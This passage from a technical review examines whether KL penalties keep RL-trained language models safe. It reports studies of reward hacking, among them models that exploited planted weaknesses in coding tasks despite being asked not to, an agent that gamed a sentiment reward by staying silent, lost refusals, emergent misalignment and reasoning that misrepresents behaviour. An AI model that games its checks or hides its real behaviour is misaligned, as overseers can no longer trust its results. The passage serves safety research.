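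Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which may still make the policy more useful. They are more worried about a fixed limit on the divergence, or a controller that adjusts β to meet a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the policy reaches the allowed divergence, making its hacks more extreme can be the most efficient way to raise the reward further, even if its ordinary responses get worse.

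The result does not apply to an answer check that gives 0 or 1, because a hack that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. However, artificially limiting an unbounded reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring texts found only very improbable ones. If a policy produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference model would exceed 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search did not cover all possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible.

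Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, then usefulness grows without limit as β falls. But errors may well depend on usefulness. For example, if a reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre responses, selecting for a very high score selects mediocre responses.

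### A reference that only imitates trusted people

The Bayesian argument depends on a trustworthy prior, but a pretrained model only approximates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a policy close to such a model does not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

For example, suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 attempts. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats, and pretraining keeps this kind of error small. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

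Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse in new situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that averages over all computable models of the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every such model, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximising the reward. Both fit all past data equally well. If adding the switch lengthens the program by 20 bits, the imitator gives the switching version at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the original, or about one part in a million. A policy that makes the same switch adds roughly 14 nats to its KL divergence once, and can maximise the reward from then on.

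More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened increases extremely slowly. The theorem matters for safety only if the policy can find a reward-maximising strategy and that strategy is harmful. It also describes an imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

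They therefore tested part of the argument on a real model, using reinforcement learning to train an agent that played a teacher in a conversation. The pretrained language model Mixtral-8x7B was the reference and also played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which is a poor measure of teaching. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, and its architecture prevented it from exceeding that budget.

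With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the agent's budget, but continuing it added very little KL divergence because the reference model then predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

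A policy that diverges from the reference by 10 nats can always produce an outcome that the reference produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains such persistent silence, so the agent was probably exploiting the difference between the imitator and real people. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. A low KL per token in a training log is therefore weak evidence that a policy behaves like the reference over a long response or agent task.

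Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary penalty with a constant coefficient. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward overwhelmed the penalty. When the coefficient was large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. This is one account of tuning in a small experiment, but it shows why a better coefficient may not make up for a bad reward.

They still prefer the KL divergence to total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities. A limit on total variation lets only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out actions the reference never takes. They propose changing the reference model instead. The new reference gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the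 remaining probability. A policy that stays close to this cautious reference is, with high probability, at least as close to the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

### Evidence from learned rewards and judges

Most experiments on over-optimisation used learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first reported in 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model to label the data for a second, proxy reward model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and measured the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues later used the gold reward model set-up for their summaries.

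The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the initial rise as proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in gold score takes four times the divergence. It also points out that the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the proxy. A KL budget that is safe for one reward model can therefore be too large for another.

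These results support the claim that a reward is more trustworthy near the reference model, but they don't show that a penalty is the best way to stay there. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have done about as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reaches a similar conclusion about explicit penalties. The comparison in *Scaling Laws* predates long reasoning runs, however, and stopping early is less useful to a developer who wants to keep training on unsolved prompts after the easy ones have saturated.

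A direct test by Ackermann and colleagues compares an exact answer check with a fallible judge. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. In half of the runs, a program checked the answer. In the others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored each response from 1 to 5, with the true answer in front of it. These are the accuracies on test questions:

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
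|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the best evidence here for the safety case. Without a penalty, the larger model learned to score well with the judge but lost nearly all of its ability to answer correctly, whereas with the penalty its accuracy ended well above where it started. For the smaller model, the penalty's advantage was about as large as the variation between runs.

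With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. A small enough β would have matched the run without a penalty, so this result mainly shows that the coefficient was too large for the task. The difference between the results with the exact check and with the judge still fits the view that a penalty helps more when the reward is easier to exploit.

Gradient regularisation did best in all four comparisons. It penalises the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often occur at narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. They estimate the penalty by computing the gradient a second time with slightly shifted weights. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds,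 a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

Gradient regularisation does not pull the policy toward a reference model, so it behaves differently from a KL penalty after the reward saturates. If every response in a group earns the same reward, both gradient estimates are zero on that group, and so is the regulariser. It therefore neither pulls the policy back toward failed responses nor restores the reference model's mix of successful ones. Its theory assumes smooth rewards and continuous actions, which text does not have. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could favour a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong.

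### Evidence from rule-based checks

A rule-based check can be easier to exploit than an answer check if it tests only one property of a response. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, includes cases of over-optimisation on prompts with verifiable constraints, where the reward depends on whether the response follows a stated instruction. Mroueh cites this finding as reward hacking under a weak penalty. *Tulu 3* also found that a lower β led to a larger divergence, but that this did not necessarily improve the verifiable reward on GSM8K and MATH. The examples of hacking show that the risk exists, but showing that a stronger penalty would have prevented it requires varying β and counting the hacks.

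UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, trained models on programming tasks that contained deliberate weaknesses. Its researchers told the models about the weaknesses and asked them not to exploit any. The first sweep covered four models, Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack for most of these values, though in one of the 32-billion-parameter runs the hacking later stopped.

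In a wider sweep that went up to β = 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the weaknesses, lower KL coefficients led to faster and more consistent hacking by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. A developer who stops training early might therefore benefit from a higher coefficient. But in a follow-up with three random seeds, the same model learned to hack both with β = 0.02 and without a penalty, and so did a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single pair of runs. The penalty mainly changed what the models wrote in their reasoning.

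This is roughly what the theory predicts. At β = 0.02, the probability of a rewarded response relative to an unrewarded one rises by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Even a hack that appears in one of a billion samples from the reference model would come to dominate if honest solutions were absent. Honest solutions were scarce because the institute had chosen problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. The institute also notes that the same few hacks worked on nearly all of the problems, which would help them spread through the shared weights.

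The experiments provide less evidence about a penalty after saturation. The institute's training code skipped updates on groups without differences in reward, so the penalty had little opportunity to act on hacking once nearly every response in a group passed that way. The experiments also don't show what happens on easier problems, where the penalised optimum would be mostly honest.

A more direct test would mix easy and hard problems that all contain the same weakness. The developer would first measure how often the reference solves each problem honestly and how often it hacks. They would then train with several values of β, keeping the penalty active in all-correct groups long after the reward has saturated. If the theory is right, the share of hacks on each problem should move toward the reference's share, with fewer hacks on the easy problems and possibly more on the hard ones.

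## The safety case: preserving behaviour that no reward tests

Developers often begin reinforcement learning with a model that refuses dangerous requests, admits when it does not know something, and reasons in readable text. A mathematics task rewards none of these behaviours. If training on hard problems damages one of them, the answer check does not detect it, and on problems the model always solves, the check no longer provides a gradient. The KL penalty is then the only term that opposes the damage. It can also protect behaviours that nobody thought to list, whereas a targeted reward, such as Mistral's bonus for consistent language, protects only the behaviour it measures.

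A small β could be enough for this, since even a tiny penalty favours the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses.

Honesty is harder to protect, because an answer check can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose the reference model cannot solve a problem. It says so half the time and guesses the other half, and 5% of its guesses are correct. Admitting ignorance earns 0, while guessing earns 0.05 on average. If the policy cannot tell good guesses from bad ones, the best policy multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. At β = 0.04, it still admits ignorance 22% of the time, but at β = 0.001 it practically never does. A small penalty therefore protects habits that don't affect the reward, but not habits that lower it.

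The penalty may keep a model's written reasoning in the reference model's language and style, but readable reasoning can still misrepresent what the model is doing. In a preliminary study for UK AISI in June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that models' written reasoning matched their output less often when training included a KL penalty.

### From mathematics prompts to other prompts

The penalty averages the divergence over the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the average does not include any change in the model's refusal of a request for help with a burglary. The penalty can preserve that refusal only because the same weights produce the responses to both kinds of prompt.

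For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, starting from the reference model, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly changes in the weights alter the responses to a given set of prompts. Mathematics problems and harmful requests have different matrices. Suppose that a certain change affects the divergence on harmful requests a thousand times as much as the divergence on mathematics problems. If it adds 0.001 nats on the mathematics problems, it adds about 1 nat on the harmful requests, which is enough to lower a refusal rate of 99% to about 64%. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this change is a millionth of a unit of reward.

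However, the reward gradient has the same limitation. If a change in the weights doesn't affect the mathematics responses, it doesn't affect their reward, so plain gradient descent does not push the weights in that direction. Adam may still move them that way somewhat, because it rescales each weight's update separately. The dangerous changes help a little with mathematics and do a lot of damage elsewhere. How common they are is an empirical question.

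The same limit applies to recovering lost refusals. After saturation, the penalty pulls the mathematics responses back toward the reference model's, but many settings of the weights produce the same mathematics responses, and not all of them restore the refusals.

### Forgetting without a penalty

On-policy training may stay close to the starting model without any penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward and no KL term, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and truthfulness. As the model got better at the new task, its scores on these benchmarks fell with supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

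Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting, the loss of old abilities, closely follows KL(reference, policy) measured on prompts from the new task. In a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones and was tested for forgetting on pictures of clothing, a quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96. Lambert quotes this figure, but R² was 0.71 for the language models. In the digit experiment, KL(policy, reference) did almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

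This is some evidence against the objection about coverage, since divergence on the training prompts did predict damage on unrelated ones. That divergence also takes the two distributions in the same order as GRPO's k3 penalty, although k3 resists newly adopted tokens only weakly. But even if divergence predicts damage well, penalising it may not be a good way to control the damage. The relationship holds across very different training methods, and reducing an already small divergence a little further may achieve nothing.

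Two further experiments tested the explanation:

- **Where the responses come from.** On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether the current policy wrote the responses and whether training used wrong answers. GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforces correct responses both forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad responses, forgot more. What mattered was therefore training on the policy's own responses, whether or not wrong answers were included.
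- **Supervised training on nearby targets.** In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence from the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This policy preserves the starting model's relative probabilities of successful responses, as does the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a very small β. If real training behaved this way, a small penalty would be redundant.

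The proof assumes that every step fits its target exactly or almost exactly, and that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form such a family. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently from the steps in the proof even when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. If one successful response is three times as likely as another, each step raises its logit (its score before the probabilities are normalised) three times as much. Common successes then gain probability at the expense of rare ones, and a KL penalty would oppose this.

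Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained the language models in *RL's Razor* with reinforcement learning. Their digit experiment included runs with a coefficient of 0.1, but they do not discuss those results separately. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) directly compared GRPO with a β of 0.05 to GRPO with no penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on tasks the models had not been trained on.

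The penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Those runs also showed the most forgetting under GRPO with the penalty. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost an average of 3.4 points on other tasks, while the loss was below 1 point in nearly all the other reported GRPO runs. The exception may matter, because a penalty can only reduce forgetting where forgetting would otherwise occur.

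Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Some of their results for the smaller models show how loose it is:

| Model and task | Training | KL(reference, policy) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, on the starting model's correct responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
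| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | Supervised, on a larger model's responses | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The model in the last row moved furthest from the reference, but it improved slightly on the other tasks. Although divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, this result is a reason not to treat a given number of nats as a safe or unsafe distance.

The results in *Retaining by Doing* are only indirect evidence about safety. Two of the five test sets behind each average measure responses to harmful requests, so a loss of 10 points on one of them would lower the average by only 2. The models also trained for just two passes through the data, so the results are weak evidence about what happens over thousands of steps after the reward has saturated. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that on-policy training does cause forgetting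 when the new task is far from what the policy already does.

### Harmfulness before and after verifiable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using 1,418 prompts that included hate speech instructions, physical dangers and other harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training, whereas it rose by 24.8 points for two reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

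The average hides a difference between starting models. Pooling the published rates over all prompts gives:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
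| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole decrease comes from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already harmful before training. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. The safest starting model had the largest increase. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five prompt collections, its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase well beyond the standard errors of about 1 point. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning on the same model, but the claim that it leaves safety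 intact is too strong for the models that were safest before training.

Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models they trained themselves, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a β of 0.001. Their ablations vary the algorithm, the model size and the task, but not the penalty, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of on-policy training. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* suggest that on-policy training may explain most of the results. Cho and colleagues also used early stopping, so their runs do not test long training after saturation.

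They argue theoretically that the penalty preserves safety. At the penalised optimum, the probability of a safe response stays the same if safety and success are statistically independent under the reference model. Otherwise, it changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy is from the reference. For a policy that always succeeds and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among successful responses, $\chi^2$ equals $1/p_{\text{ref}} - 1$. If the reference solves a prompt 10% of the time, the limit is 3, or 300 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100 points. Even if the reference solves the prompt 90% of the time, the limit is 33 points.

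The argument also assumes that training reaches the optimum on the prompt in question. A harmful request that never appears in training has no term in the objective, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it, and the measurements are better evidence than the theory.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also show why a faulty reference is a problem. That model gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts, and the rate fell to 39% because the policy moved away from the reference. A penalty that perfectly preserved the model's behaviour would have kept the rate at about 60%. Even a reference that developers have trained and tested for safety can have faults they missed, such as a tendency to agree with users' false claims, and the penalty preserves those too.

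### KL terms against emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write code with hidden security holes may later suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. Training on harmless reward hacks can also cause this effect, so it could occur in reinforcement learning if a policy learns to exploit its checker.

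The best evidence that a KL term can prevent this comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. In some runs they added a KL term toward the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1. They computed it only on the fine-tuning data, so it did not directly constrain the model's answers to the general questions they later tested it on.

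They also tried mixing in 5% of harmless examples from a separate data set. In one version, the original model wrote the responses to a random sample of prompts. In another, the researchers selected examples with answers that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did. These are averages over the four areas:

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the trained area |
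|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL term on the fine-tuning data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Original model's responses to other prompts | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL term reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 92%, although it acted only on prompts from the trained area. This shows that a penalty's effect can spread through shared weights. But the conditions were favourable because the harmful change was visible in the responses to the training prompts, so the KL term could oppose it directly. A model that loses its refusals during mathematics training, by contrast, may show almost no sign of this in its solutions.

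The last column measures how well the models learned what the fine-tuning data taught. With the KL term, they learned about half as much of the narrow misconduct, so part of the protection came from learning less. The KL term also limited learning on some harmless tasks. When the training data gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, models without the KL term answered 30% to 38% of the problems correctly, while those with it stayed at 0% to 1%. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL term did no harm.

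Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a little further training without the KL term is enough for the misalignment to spread. A developer who uses a penalty in one stage of training and drops it in the next could therefore lose its protection.

In a GRPO test on GSM8K, Kaczér and colleagues found an accuracy of 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a β of 0.1 and 91.3% with 5% of the separate data mixed in. They used only 100 test problems and three random seeds, so chance could explain these differences. They reported only accuracy for this test, so we don't know whether the penalty would have preserved good behaviour in reinforcement learning.

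### A penalty on separate safety prompts

Mixing in the original model's responses is closer to a KL penalty than it looks. Supervised training on responses sampled from the reference minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi_\theta) + H(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the entropy $H$ of the reference does not depend on the weights being trained. On average, then, this defence applies a penalty of KL(reference, policy) to separate prompts. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, it protected the model about as well as the KL term on the fine-tuning data and did not interfere with learning the task. Its main disadvantage was that it left far more incoherent answers, although fewer on average than with no defence. Each result comes from a single run, and the extra prompts were harmless questions and not harmful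 requests.

Ouyang and colleagues likewise got better results for InstructGPT by mixing in pretraining text than by strengthening the KL penalty. That text also covered material outside the main training task.

In reinforcement learning, a developer could add a second penalty with its own coefficient:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[r] - \beta_{\text{task}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[\mathrm{KL}] - \beta_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\mathrm{KL}].$$

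Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ averages over the mathematics problems and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}$ over a set of safety prompts. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{safe}}$ can be much larger than $\beta_{\text{task}}$, because the model has nothing new to learn on the safety prompts. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the divergence on those requests is 0.14 nats. The penalty is then 0.14 units of reward at $\beta_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and 0.00014 at a coefficient of 0.001. On the mathematics problems, a coefficient of 1 would prevent much of the learning.

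Even if the developer set $\beta_{\text{task}}$ to zero, the safety prompts would provide a gradient each time they were sampled, provided refusals had become less common. The two goals could conflict because they share the same weights, so a very large $\beta_{\text{safe}}$ might slow the mathematics training.

A separate penalty gives up some of the KL penalty's broad protection, because the developer has to choose the prompts, and whether habits outside those prompts survive again depends on shared weights. A set of only harmful requests could also miss a growing tendency to refuse harmless ones, so it should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and questions that the model cannot answer.

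Another approach is to reward the safe behaviour itself. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes GRPO training with an exact answer check for mathematics and a second language model that judges safety and refusals. This training uses no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss.

A safety reward from a judge can saturate too, and it gives no gradient when every response in a group is safe. A KL penalty on the same prompts still applies then, and it penalizes changes in tone or honesty that the judge does not score. The judge can also make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. But the penalty can at best keep the model as safe as the reference, and a safety reward can make it safer.
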